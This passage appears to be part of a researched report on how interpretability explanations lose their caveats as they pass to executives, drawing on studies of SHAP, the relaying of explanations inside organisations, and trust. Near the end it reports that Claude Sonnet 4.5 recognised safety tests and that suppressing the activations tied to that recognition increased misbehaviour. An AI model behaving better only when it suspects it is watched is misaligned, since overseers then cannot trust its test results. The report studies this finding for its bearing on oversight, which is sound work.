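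The evidence fits a view between these two. Specialists as a group find their mistakes, which is a good reason to trust a result that has survived several years of attempts to break it. It is a much weaker reason to trust one auditor's reading of a new model when she is working under a deadline and no rival team is checking her work. She is in roughly the same position as a data scientist with a new chart, except that she has better tests available. Nobody seems to have measured how often specialists run them. A direct experiment would adapt the one with scrambled SHAP charts. Researchers would give auditors SAE features with some labels swapped and record whether the auditors blame the labels, blame the model or notice nothing.

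Several proposals would make the tests routine. Lin and Liu want any paper with a causal claim to identify it as causal in the abstract, name the method that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting comparisons with randomised networks and a measure of uncertainty. If several explanations fit equally well, as with A and B, it recommends reporting all of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives a safety reason for such standards, warning that reporting unstable results as single answers can create unjustified confidence in a model.

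Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative review, in which researchers would post replications, failed experiments and criticisms on a shared platform. Others could revise these posts at any time, and each claim would link to its evidence and assumptions. Practices that proved useful would become guidelines. For example, an auditor might check how often an SAE feature fails to activate when its supposed concept is present, or repeat a patching experiment with several sets of prompts. The platform depends on people taking part, and Lan and colleagues say nobody should rely on such a system until researchers have tested and refined it. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

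Disclosure helps only if readers use it, and most people in the SHAP experiments couldn't explain the scores even with a tutorial. Specialists would probably do better with a list of assumptions, but none of these proposals includes a test of whether such a list changes how much anyone trusts the claim.

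## How explanations change on the way to managers and executives

A list of assumptions can help only the people who see it, and executives usually see a version of the explanation that somebody has shortened for a meeting or a slide. Most of the evidence comes from the people who pass explanations on, so it shows more about how explanations change than about how executives interpret them.

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people at 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Model builders often had to explain their models to product managers, auditors and subject experts who knew little about machine learning, and they struggled to work out what these colleagues didn't know. Many said persuading others to trust a model often took priority in this work, and an explanation written for that purpose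 is likely to differ from one written to find bugs.

### Conclusions that travel without their doubts

When an analyst reports a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it, the conclusion looks more certain to the next person than it is. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. They pointed out that someone who receives only the conclusion can do little to check it and has to rely on whoever sent it.

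*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) describes a case at a large American e-commerce and media company where Passi worked as a data scientist for six months. The data science team had built two models to predict which customers would cancel a service. Only about 30% of the customers the better model flagged went on to cancel. The team decided this was better than nothing, and replaced the model's yes-or-no labels with a list of customers ranked by risk. The team's director said the change would "deemphasize the 30%".

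The team then showed the results to two business analysts, along with a slide that ranked the model's inputs by importance. Within minutes, both analysts called the results useful. In an hour-long meeting, the model's performance came up once and nobody looked at any customer accounts. The director asked whether the ranking matched the analysts' gut feeling, and one replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on."

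The ranking was weak evidence that the model worked, because a model can rely on sensible inputs and still be wrong about 70% of the customers it flags. But the analysts agreed only to a pilot to test whether acting on the list reduced cancellations, which was reasonable given their doubts about the model. It would have been riskier for someone to tell an executive that "the analysts found it useful" as a reason to skip the pilot.

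One person Hong and colleagues interviewed had spent years winning over internal reviewers at financial companies. He gave them plots and other information so that they could "carry that up the chain". Their trust eventually allowed his team to use more kinds of model with less monitoring. He had also found that LIME's results changed with the random seed, and he regarded even SHAP's as estimates, but a plot doesn't show these doubts unless someone writes them on it.

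Another interviewee worried that when many teams do this at once, each team hears that the others trust their AI systems and builds on that, which produces "layered assumptions on top of assumptions". Passi and Jackson also saw business staff assume that results were correct because they trusted the person who presented them.

### Associations that become causes

People can easily restate feature-attribution scores as claims about causes. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. One of these organisations, which explains credit-risk models for financial institutions, converts Shapley scores into percentages. The paper gives the example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Customer-support staff can use such statements to answer questions about a decision, and the organisation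 hopes to eventually show the statements to applicants.

The percentage is the size of one score divided by the total size of all the scores:

share of input i = |φᵢ| / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₖ|)

Suppose the average applicant has a 20% predicted risk of default. For one applicant, age adds 22 percentage points, income subtracts 14 and existing debt adds 4. Ignoring signs, these contributions total 40 points, so age's share is 55%. The predicted risk rises by only 12 points, to 32%, because income offsets much of age's effect. Age alone added nearly twice the net increase, but "55% of the decision" suggests that it supplied about half of the result.

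From the words "decided by", a listener could also reasonably conclude that the model would have approved the same person at a different age, or even that age makes people default, but the score supports neither claim.

### Narrow results that become general

The same organisation planned to average Shapley scores over everyone who received the same decision. It could then tell risk analysts that age mattered most, on average, for people who were denied a loan. As with capital gain in the census model, this could be true even if age had little effect on most of their decisions. Shortening the finding to "we reject people because of their age" would then be wrong for most of them.

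Some explanations can't sensibly be averaged. Another organisation in the study used heatmaps to see which parts of a driver's face a smile detector relied on. Its engineers could check the maps for one video, but its vice president of AI thought the team would learn very little from combining them across videos.

People can also pass on performance figures without saying which cases they cover. In a second project that Passi and Jackson followed, a data scientist had to predict whether people seeking car loans had credit scores above 500. Many of the scores in his data were recorded only as falling between 476 and 525. He deleted everyone in that range and reached an accuracy of 76%. That figure doesn't measure accuracy for borderline applicants, who are probably the hardest to classify. Anyone who repeats it without mentioning the deletion is making a much broader claim than he tested.

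### Findings left out and stories added

Explanations for busy people have to leave out some inputs. A data scientist working on a healthcare model told Hong and colleagues that a ranking of 200 inputs would be useless to a doctor who always looks at the same five things. Choosing which inputs to show took several discussions. Such selection makes an explanation usable, but it favours what the reader already expects. If the model wrongly relied on an input outside those five, the doctor might never learn of it.

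Organisations also select explanations by whether they look right. Bhatt and colleagues found that organisations generally treated subject experts' judgment as the standard for a correct explanation, and some had experts review explanations before users saw them. The credit-risk organisation found that LIME's explanations, unlike SHAP's, often failed to match human intuition. There were good reasons to doubt LIME, since it can be unstable. But an organisation that discards every surprising explanation will also discard faithful ones, such as the curve with a jump at age 38.

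When an awkward finding does reach the meeting, the presenter may offer a story to explain it. In the cancellation project, a business analyst asked why an input that the company considered important was missing from the model's top ten. The project manager replied that the company might already be paying attention to it, so it no longer separated customers who left from those who stayed. This is possible, and the team could have tested it by checking whether the input had mattered more two years earlier, since one of its two models used 24 months of data.

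The project manager also argued that models can find things people don't know. If a familiar ranking confirms the model and an unfamiliar one counts as a discovery, no ranking can count against it. Business staff sometimes resisted this reasoning. In a different project, they rejected a model whose results matched everything they already believed, because they learned nothing from it.

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) offers a theory of why this happens. It draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who held that people shape their conclusions partly for the audience they expect to judge them, and stop looking for an explanation once they have a plausible one. The paper applies these ideas to interpretability as claims to be tested. They fit the project manager's answer, which was good enough for the meeting whether or not it was true.

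Presenters sometimes have to translate an explanation because their audience can't understand it. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, from developers to senior executives. One had shown SHAP plots to a bank's business team, who were used to regression coefficients and couldn't understand the plots. The data scientists had to build a "translation layer" by hand, sorting the inputs into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex relationship to the prediction.

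This gave the business team something it could use, and the model later helped the bank increase its credit-card customers by 40%. But the categories lose detail. A curve that jumps at exactly 38 would probably be labeled "complex", as would curves that have nothing wrong with them. The growth in customers also doesn't show that anyone understood the model correctly.

### Developers writing for nurses and patients

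The field studies describe what people do but can't show how often their explanations fail. For *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 194 graduate students the same writing task. Most had some experience in data science or software engineering, and all had attended lectures and a lab session on explanation methods. They had to explain a device that uses a photograph of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, from 0 to 4. The task took about eight hours and included a handbook for the nurses or volunteers using the device and a handout on one patient's result.

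In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy on explaining AI systems. The versions differed in length and in the purpose they stated, such as preserving people's dignity. Students had to assess their own compliance, but it didn't affect their grades. In the second experiment, 70 students received a detailed policy, and the researchers graded them on following it.

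The six versions of the policy produced little difference in compliance or quality. The researchers found four common faults across the two experiments:

| Fault | How common |
|---|---|
| Even an expert could not make sense of the explanation, or it was technically wrong | 7% of patient handouts, 12% of handbooks |
| The reader would need to know machine learning | 88% of all explanations |
| A patient would need medical knowledge | 22% of patient handouts |
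| The explanation ignored how people would use the device | 66% of all explanations |

Students wrote as if for other developers. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels in a photograph as a list of numbers. More often, students highlighted parts of the image without saying what the highlights meant, or used terms such as "confusion matrix" (a table of a model's right and wrong answers).

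Grading raised compliance with almost every requirement, but the explanations remained hard to understand. Ignoring how people would use the device was the only fault that became significantly less common, mainly in the handbooks. With grading, 24% of handbooks still had this fault, compared with 79% of patient handouts. Across both experiments, only four patient handouts used language that a 13- or 14-year-old could read, as the policy required. Some students thought this requirement conflicted with the complexity of the subject, and one argued that engineers should spend their time on systems instead of documentation.

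The comparison between experiments does not isolate the effect of enforcement, because the two groups took the course in different semesters and the researchers told only the second group whom to write for. Knowing the audience should have made the second group's explanations better, so their small improvement is striking. The more serious limitation is that the researchers judged the explanations themselves, and no nurses or patients tried to use them.

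A handout that the researchers considered suitable for patients shows how hard the task is. It begins, "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy, a serious condition", and tells the patient to see a specialist urgently. This is clear and useful, but the diagnosis is a prediction from a model that is sometimes wrong, and the student made the sentence readable partly by leaving out that uncertainty.

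None of the students wrote for an executive. They also had no clinic colleagues to consult, whereas a company's data scientist can ask the business team what it needs. But data scientists can easily make the same mistake of writing for people like themselves when their readers are managers, and the experiment suggests that adopting a policy won't be enough to fix it.

### Intermediaries who replace the prediction

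Some organisations make translating an algorithm's output for managers a separate job. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg et al., 2022) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police as they introduced an algorithm to predict crime. Intelligence officers had to translate its predictions for police management, though the algorithm was too opaque for them to see how it reached its results.

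At first they acted as messengers, passing the predictions on. Later they interpreted the predictions, and eventually they became curators who decided what management would receive. By that stage they were replacing predictions with their own judgment.

The intelligence officers may have improved the advice by adding knowledge of local crime that the algorithm lacked. But *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, a related paper by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, found that police officers increasingly believed algorithmic decisions were superior and objective, even though the recommendations that reached them were largely subjective. They could credit the algorithm for an intelligence officer's insight when a recommendation worked, and when one failed, nobody could easily tell whether the algorithm or the intelligence officer had been wrong.

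This goes further than adding a story to a chart, because the message may no longer include the original result. The same thing could gradually happen at a company if its managers learned to ask one trusted data scientist what the model "really" means. They would then need to know which parts of her answer came from the tool and which came from her.

### One explanation in four versions

No published study appears to have followed an explanation from an interpretability tool through every retelling to an executive's decision. Passi and Jackson's account of the cancellation project comes closest. They recorded the presentation of the ranking and the analysts' reactions, but their account ends with the agreement to run a pilot. A full study would collect each email and slide, and ask each recipient what they believed about the model afterward.

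The following example is constructed. A bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will default, and an analyst runs SHAP on 400 people it rejected.

| Who | Version | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst, to her team lead | "For the 400 app applicants the model rejected in March, debt-to-income ratio has the highest average SHAP score, 9 points of risk against 8 for time in current job. When I retrained the model five times, time in job came first twice. For the 60 applicants under 25, length of credit history comes first. Also, 70 people have been in their job for exactly 41 months, which is the average, so I suspect someone filled in blanks." | Nothing yet |
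| Team lead, to the head of lending | "Debt is the main reason the model rejects app applicants. That makes sense, because people with a lot of debt have less room for emergencies." | The doubts, the younger applicants and the odd job data are gone, and there is a new story about emergencies |
| Slide for the executive | "Why we decline applicants: too much debt. Validated with SHAP." | A result about app users in March now covers all applicants |
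| Executive, to the marketing team | "The AI has shown that debt makes our customers default. If we help people pay some of it off, we can approve them." | A description of the model has become a cause of default and a piece of advice |

Nobody in this example lied. The team lead cut a long message to the part that seemed important, and his story about emergencies is plausible. The words "Validated with SHAP" probably did more harm than he intended. SHAP doesn't validate a model, but the name of a tool alone can be reassuring. Several people told Hong and colleagues that offering any explanation could signal due diligence to others. A research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that executives had promoted explainability strongly and that it sometimes became a box to tick.

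The executive is about to pay for a campaign based on a finding the analyst never made. She could test part of the idea in a few minutes by lowering each applicant's debt ratio by 10 percentage points and running the model again. Suppose this turns 36 of the 400 rejections into approvals. The campaign would then help about 9% of these applicants, even if all of them lowered their debt ratios by that much and nothing else about them changed.

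### A slide that keeps the doubts

A better slide would carry enough of the analyst's message for the executive to see what she can and cannot conclude from it.

| Part of the slide | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | Debt and time in job both weigh heavily when the model rejects app applicants. |
| Scope | 400 app applicants whom the model rejected in March. For the 60 under 25, length of credit history came first. |
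| Method | SHAP scores, which divide each prediction among the model's inputs. They don't show why people default. |
| Checks made | We retrained the model five times. Debt came first three times and time in job twice. Cutting everyone's debt ratio by 10 points reversed 36 of the 400 rejections. |
| Disagreement | 70 people have identical job data, probably because someone filled in blanks. The analyst thinks this could change the ranking. The team lead doubts it. |
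| What would change our conclusion | Corrected job data that alter the ranking, or different results for applicants at branches. |

This is a little over a hundred words, so it still fits on one slide. The finding no longer states what ranked first, because the ranking changed too easily when the analyst retrained the model. The scope limits the result to the people she studied. The row on checks is most likely to stop the campaign.

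The disagreement row is probably the hardest to include, because the team lead may not want his superiors to see an argument within his team. But it is useful because it shows what to work on next. If the executive wants a firmer answer, she can ask the team to find the missing job dates. The last row also commits the team in advance, so the team can't easily explain away a different result later.

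If the executive will read only one sentence, it could be: "The model's March app rejections depended heavily on debt and time in job, but paying off some debt would reverse few of them." This omits a lot, including the suspicious job data, but it prevents the most damaging mistake. The original slide was even shorter, but its main fault was keeping the wrong words.

### Narratives written by language models

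Companies have begun to use language models for this rewriting. Evite and colleagues interviewed finance professionals, one of whom used them to make Shapley values easier to understand. Another insisted on constant manual checking and warned that a readable explanation may have little to do with what the model used.

Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Are You Explaining To?*, measured some of these errors. They built a system that turns SHAP scores for diabetes and stroke predictions into separate explanations for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Each explanation starts from the same fixed record of the prediction and its scores. One language model plans the explanation, a second writes it, and a third checks it and can return it for up to two revisions. The instructions forbid claims about causes or treatment.

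The researchers used another language model to extract each account's claims about the inputs, and compared these with the SHAP scores. They also asked five people from each audience to read six accounts and rate, from 1 to 5, whether the explanations had increased their trust in the AI system.

| Audience | Agreement on direction of effect | Agreement on order of inputs | Increased trust, from 1 to 5 |
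|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 100% | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| Data scientists | 100% | 98.8% | 3.3 |
| Patients | 69.8% | 78.9% | 3.0 |

The patient versions were much less faithful on both measures. Some directions may have been counted as lost because the text was vague, and the measurement depends on a language model reading the text correctly. But some drafts did reverse directions. One draft for a stroke patient listed the main inputs as reasons the model had predicted a stroke, although the patient's hypertension and gender had lowered the prediction. The checking model caught this and sent the draft back.

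The change in order was partly deliberate. Inputs that patients could change, such as body mass index, moved up by an average of 0.62 places, while others, such as age, moved down by 0.30. This may encourage patients to act, but it also makes the model appear to have relied on those inputs more than it did. A summary for executives could easily have the same bias. One data scientist told Hong and colleagues that the top few inputs are usually obvious, and that the interesting ones start around fifth or sixth place, where the business may find something new that it could influence.

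A simpler approach kept more of the evidence. A single language model, given the same record and told to write for patients, preserved the direction of about 99% of effects. But when three other language models ranked accounts from 14 versions of these and similar systems, they preferred the more elaborate system's patient accounts. A company that chooses software by how well its text reads could therefore pick a system that loses more of the original explanation.

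The trust ratings come from only 15 readers. They don't show whether that trust was justified, because the study didn't test whether readers trusted accurate accounts more than inaccurate ones. The diabetes model was right 68% of the time, on data where guessing would be right about half the time, so it isn't obvious that an explanation should increase a clinician's trust in it. The researchers call this part of the study preliminary.

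None of the accounts was written for a manager. A company that tries this with managers would do well to use the same kind of fixed record, so that every version stays attached to the original scores. It could then use a short program to check that each input in the summary has the right direction and rank. The program wouldn't catch an invented story or a missing caveat, so someone who understands the analysis would still have to read the text.

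### When a simplification becomes a distortion

Explanations have to leave some things out. March and Simon saw uncertainty absorption as a normal part of how organisations work, since a company could do very little if every manager had to repeat the analyses done by the people below her. More detail can also make an explanation worse. In the car-loan project, the data scientist described his model's algorithm at length. The formulas overwhelmed the business team, who still didn't know why the model made particular decisions and wouldn't agree even to a pilot. Clinicians told Nahar and colleagues that they wanted patient handouts to contain less information than even the best students had included.

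Another finance professional in Evite and colleagues' study described a sensible compromise in which the customer hears a simple explanation, such as "no, because your balance is too low", while developers and auditors can trace the decision back through increasingly technical records. The simple explanation is acceptable because they can use those records to check it.

This suggests a test for whether a shortened explanation has become a distortion. The explanation must still be true of the model, and learning the omitted facts should not change the decision-maker's choice, change her confidence in it much, or lead her to ask for another check.

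The bank's slide fails both parts. Its claim that the model rejects applicants because of debt isn't true of applicants in general, and the executive would probably drop the campaign if she knew it would help only 9% of the people studied. The healthcare model's short list passes if the inputs it omits wouldn't change what the doctor does. In the cancellation project, the answer depends on how the company uses the list. If staff only phone the customers on it, a wrong prediction only leads to an unnecessary call. If the company gives each of them a discount, about 70% of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway, so the slide has to include the 30% figure.

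A handout can leave out the chance of error when knowing it wouldn't change what the patient should do. A patient told "Your eye scan shows proliferative diabetic retinopathy" should see a specialist even though the result could be a false alarm. But a handout that says "Your eye scan shows no retinopathy" ought to mention that the device could have missed the disease, because a patient who knew that might be more careful to come back for the next screening.

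The person who shortens an explanation will struggle to apply the test herself, because she already knows what she left out. She could ask a colleague to read only the short version and say what he would do next, then show him the full version and see whether he changes his mind. One such conversation would be enough to discover that people read the bank's slide as advice to pay off debt.

The test also works only if she knows what decision the explanation is for. The bank's slide answered a question about rejections but ended up supporting a marketing campaign. *Sensible AI* recommends being reluctant to simplify anomalies, a habit of organisations that manage dangerous work reliably. For the bank, this would mean keeping the 70 identical job records on the slide even if they seem irrelevant to the current decision, because the next person to use the slide may be making a different one.

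## Trust in explanations received second-hand

The executive who read "Validated with SHAP" on the bank's slide could not see the scores behind it, so she had to judge the claim by what she knew about the subject and about the person telling her.

An explanation has also had more chances to go wrong by the time it reaches a decision-maker. Suppose each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time: the tool describes the model correctly, the analyst reads the output correctly, and the summary keeps the analyst's meaning. If the errors are unrelated, all three steps succeed only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An executive who has correctly heard that the tool is 90% reliable will trust the summary too much if they assume it is just as reliable.

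*Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (2021), a paper about the European Central Bank, suggests that people who review a model's decisions may need "an explanation of an explanation", and that high-stakes decision-makers need something even less technical. It adds that these decision-makers might want to check that methods for explaining individual decisions are available. Their availability is easy to confirm, but it doesn't show that the explanations are correct. Martens and colleagues warn that explanations can create an illusion of accountability in this way, while the real reasons for a decision go unexamined.

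Decision-makers also have reasons to prefer explanations that are easy to repeat. The finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed treated accuracy and legal compliance as basic requirements, but ease of understanding affected whether people trusted a system, used it and could defend it. Many people in such jobs have to write a note for a supervisor or answer a regulator's question, so they often have to pass on the explanations they receive.

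### Explanations with nothing in them

In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. When she wanted to copy only five pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% if she said she was in a rush. If she said "because I have to make copies", which gave them no new information, 93% agreed.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Ten saw real ones, which described how the app used her age, weight and height to work out her needs and how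 certain it was. The app recommended salad for lunch in all three groups.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were so small that the researchers described the results without testing them statistically. In one of the supposedly empty explanations, participants were told they would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This gives no reason to believe the algorithm, but it includes a promise, which some participants mentioned when they explained their choice. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an unsupported assurance as well as the effect of the word "because". The phrase "validated with SHAP" is the same kind of assurance.

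An explanation's content can strongly affect trust when it touches on something the reader cares about. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that an explanation could closely match a model's predictions while misrepresenting how the model made them. Most of the law students who read such an explanation trusted the model, but hardly any of them trusted it when they saw how it really worked.

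In other experiments, people resisted the AI's advice. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with an AI system's help. Some saw bogus explanations, which the researchers define as plausible but not very faithful. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants in general tended to go with their own intuition. Most people have opinions about pop songs, so they had something to compare the explanation with. The nutrition app's users had much less basis for comparison, as does an executive hearing about a model's internal workings.

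*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) found that good explanations improved the decisions of domain experts in real job tasks. Those experts could compare each explanation with the case in front of them, which someone who approves the system from a slide usually can't do.

### What professionals take from an explanation

The most detailed evidence on professionals comes from Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) in *Expl(AI)ned*. They asked 153 people from the German property industry how much attributes such as a balcony raised or lowered an apartment's listing price. The experts then priced apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne. One group had no help, another saw a model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP scores in euros. Afterwards, the researchers asked about the attributes again.

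They treated each new belief as a mixture:

belief afterwards = a × belief before + (1 − a) × explanation

Suppose an agent initially thinks a balcony adds €4,000, and its SHAP score is €8,000. If the weight she gives the score, 1 − a, is 0.25, her new estimate is €5,000. People who saw only predictions hardly changed their beliefs about the attributes. Those who also saw SHAP scores moved their beliefs towards the scores, by about 25 percentage points more than the other groups.

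How much the experts changed their views depended on what they already believed. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming a belief if the two agreed on whether the attribute raised or lowered the price. The table gives the weight experts put on the explanation, calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Beliefs | Explanation conflicted | Explanation confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
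| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The gap in the middle row could be due to chance. Confident and unconfident experts gave about the same weight to explanations that confirmed their beliefs, but confident experts gave only a third as much weight to conflicting explanations as unconfident experts did. The researchers call this confirmation bias, because a person who updated her beliefs rationally would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them.

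That standard assumes the expert knows how reliable the explanation is. If she doesn't, a result that contradicts something she knows well is also evidence that the tool is wrong, and discounting it can be reasonable. But how much she discounts it depends on her confidence, which may have little to do with whether she is right, so her trust may be poorly calibrated. A lending executive who is sure that debt causes defaults would readily accept the bank's slide. She would probably give less weight to a warning that the model's ranking depends on faulty job records.

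The experts also applied their changed beliefs to places the explanations didn't cover. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP scores linked a high local share of Green voters to higher prices. The experts then estimated the price of an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany. Those who had seen the scores gave estimates 34% lower than the unaided group's if the district had few Green voters, and 16.5% higher if it had many. Their estimates were not significantly more or less accurate. They had treated a description of how a model priced apartments in two rich cities as a fact about housing in general, much as the bank's executive had generalized from a result about one month's app applicants.

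Explanations can also distort attention. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service who used a model as a decision aid. Wan, Belo and colleagues argue that an explanation containing an input that conflicts with a person's beliefs can draw attention to that input and away from other relevant ones. This is compatible with the property experiment, since people can spend a lot of time on a surprising claim and still refuse to believe it. In a meeting, one odd input could take up the whole discussion.

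*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that when people could read the reasoning a language model wrote before answering, they trusted it more but made less use of knowledge that only they had. An executive's main contribution to a review is often knowledge that the model lacks, such as a planned change to the bank's lending rules, so a fluent explanation could make her review less useful.

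### When the decision-maker would rather not know

All these experiments gave people the explanation, but at work decision-makers can often choose whether to ask for one. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports research by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed whether race or gender had affected the rating. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment.

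This is an unusual kind of under-use because the participants didn't doubt the explanation. They wanted the benefit of the prediction without learning something that might make it hard to accept. Harvard's D3 research institute warns executives that their staff may behave this way in hiring, pricing and healthcare too. It also warns that teams may spend too little on explanations, even where explanations would help experts combine their own knowledge with a prediction. The warning applies equally to the executives, since their bonuses may depend on a product's launch.

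Self-interest can also affect how people judge what they see. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) showed people charts of biased models. The better they understood a type of chart, the less they trusted the model, mainly because they could see the bias. But they trusted the model significantly more if they believed it would give them a loan. If decision-makers react the same way, a clear chart will do less to lower trust among those who stand to gain from the model.

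### How far these results apply to executives

Experiments with working managers are rare, and the participants described here differ from executives. The nutrition app's users had nothing at stake, and Chan's participants were playing a role. The property experts knew their market, as many executives do, but they were pricing apartments, not deciding whether to adopt the pricing model.

The larger difference is that software delivered all of these explanations, whereas an executive normally hears from a colleague she can question and may have worked with for years. This could make her trust better calibrated if she has learned which analysts volunteer their doubts. It could also make it worse. Passi and Jackson saw business staff accept results because they trusted the presenter, and a presenter who is generally honest and competent can still be wrong about a particular model.

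Responsibility could also make executives either more or less critical of an explanation. An executive who will have to answer for a bad model has a reason to ask hard questions, but also a reason to want a document showing that somebody checked. The evidence indicates that people with professional knowledge can be swayed by an assurance that has little support, and that they more readily accept explanations that fit what they already think. Nothing suggests that executives are immune, but none of these experiments measures how strong the effects are in a boardroom.

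Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones, as well as with no explanation, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of receiving any explanation. A company could try this by showing some reviewers a full account of a model and others a slide that says only that the team has explained it. If both groups approve the model equally often, the account isn't influencing the decision.

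### The claim that the black box was solved

In November 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz sent an open letter to President Biden about AI policy. The firm acknowledged that supporters of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, whose reasoning people can't see, but wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reproduces the passage and notes that the firm also sent it to the UK Parliament.

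The British version was a submission to a House of Lords committee investigating large language models. Elsewhere in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*, Andreessen Horowitz argued that open-source models help academic researchers and that overbearing regulation would weaken the West against China. The sentence about black boxes countered an objection to that argument. If nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does, lawmakers have a reason to be careful about letting anyone download it.

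According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, made the same claim to a US Senate forum. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he told the forum that alarming predictions about AI came with little or no data, and warned that policy made without "evidence-based discourse" could hold back useful innovation.

Interpretability researchers rejected the claim. *Lies and deception* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called it "massively against the scientific consensus" and said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. John Carmack, a well-known programmer who had signed the letter to Biden, said that he hadn't proofread the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect", but that he didn't care much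 about the issue. *If Anyone Builds It* says that neither the firm nor the signatories are known to have corrected the record with either government.

Both accounts come from opponents of the firm. *Lies and deception* attacks its campaign against an AI safety bill in California, and If Anyone Builds It is the companion website to a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The concessions by Casado and Carmack matter more because they came from people on the other side. They establish that the claim was false and that at least one signatory hadn't checked it. The word "lies" also implies that the people who drafted the claim knew it was false, which the concessions don't establish.

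"Black box" can mean that people don't know how a model works in general, or that they can't explain how it reached a particular answer. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* argues that people do know how a language model works in general, which is to respond to text by generating similar text, but can't explain how its billions of connections produce a particular answer. The letter referred to models "where the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent", which is the second meaning. That problem remained unsolved, so the distinction doesn't make the letter's sentence correct.

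Anyone could have found the error on the bank's slide by comparing it with the analyst's message. But Andreessen Horowitz's sentence named no advance, paper or tool. There was no original finding to compare it with, so keeping more caveats would not have helped.

Press coverage of the robot experiment by Ehsan and colleagues shows a milder and more typical distortion. Someone who reads only the headline of VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021) could take it as a finding about doctors or bankers, but the participants rated cartoon-like robots in a field of boulders. The article itself accurately describes the two groups as people with and without a background in AI, so opening it is enough to correct that impression.

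To guard against findings distorted in relay, the decision-maker should ask to see the version before the summary. When a claim comes from an advocate, she should ask which finding it rests on, then ask someone who knows the field and gains nothing from the answer. In 2023, one email to an interpretability researcher would have been enough to check the claim.

Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the economist Tyler Cowen and a dozen or so others also signed the letter to Biden. To a reader in the White House, their signatures would look like many separate checks, but a signature adds no assurance if the signer hasn't proofread the letter. The accounts of the episode don't cover whether the President or the Lords committee believed the sentence, so the case is evidence of what decision-makers receive, not of how they react.

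### Interpretability in decisions to release a model

Even the leaders of AI companies receive explanations second-hand. Their interpretability researchers examine a new model and summarise the findings for them, and the company then publishes a shorter version in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an early example of a release document that includes an interpretability finding of this kind. During safety tests, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, which raised the question of whether its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. When researchers suppressed activation patterns connected with this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The finding gave readers a reason to trust the model's good test results somewhat less, but it didn't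 replace those results, and Anthropic released the model.

This is a sensible use of an uncertain tool. The researchers changed the model's activations and measured its behaviour, so the main result didn't depend on anyone's label for a feature. The label still affected how to interpret that result. If the patterns represented something broader than suspicion of being tested, such as a general sense that a situation is odd, suppressing them could cause misbehaviour for other reasons.

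Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes that interpretability tools will eventually play a larger part in decisions. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he admitted that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He wrote that for decades most people thought it impossible to understand what goes on inside AI models, and he described how researchers had begun to do it. He set the company a goal of being able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

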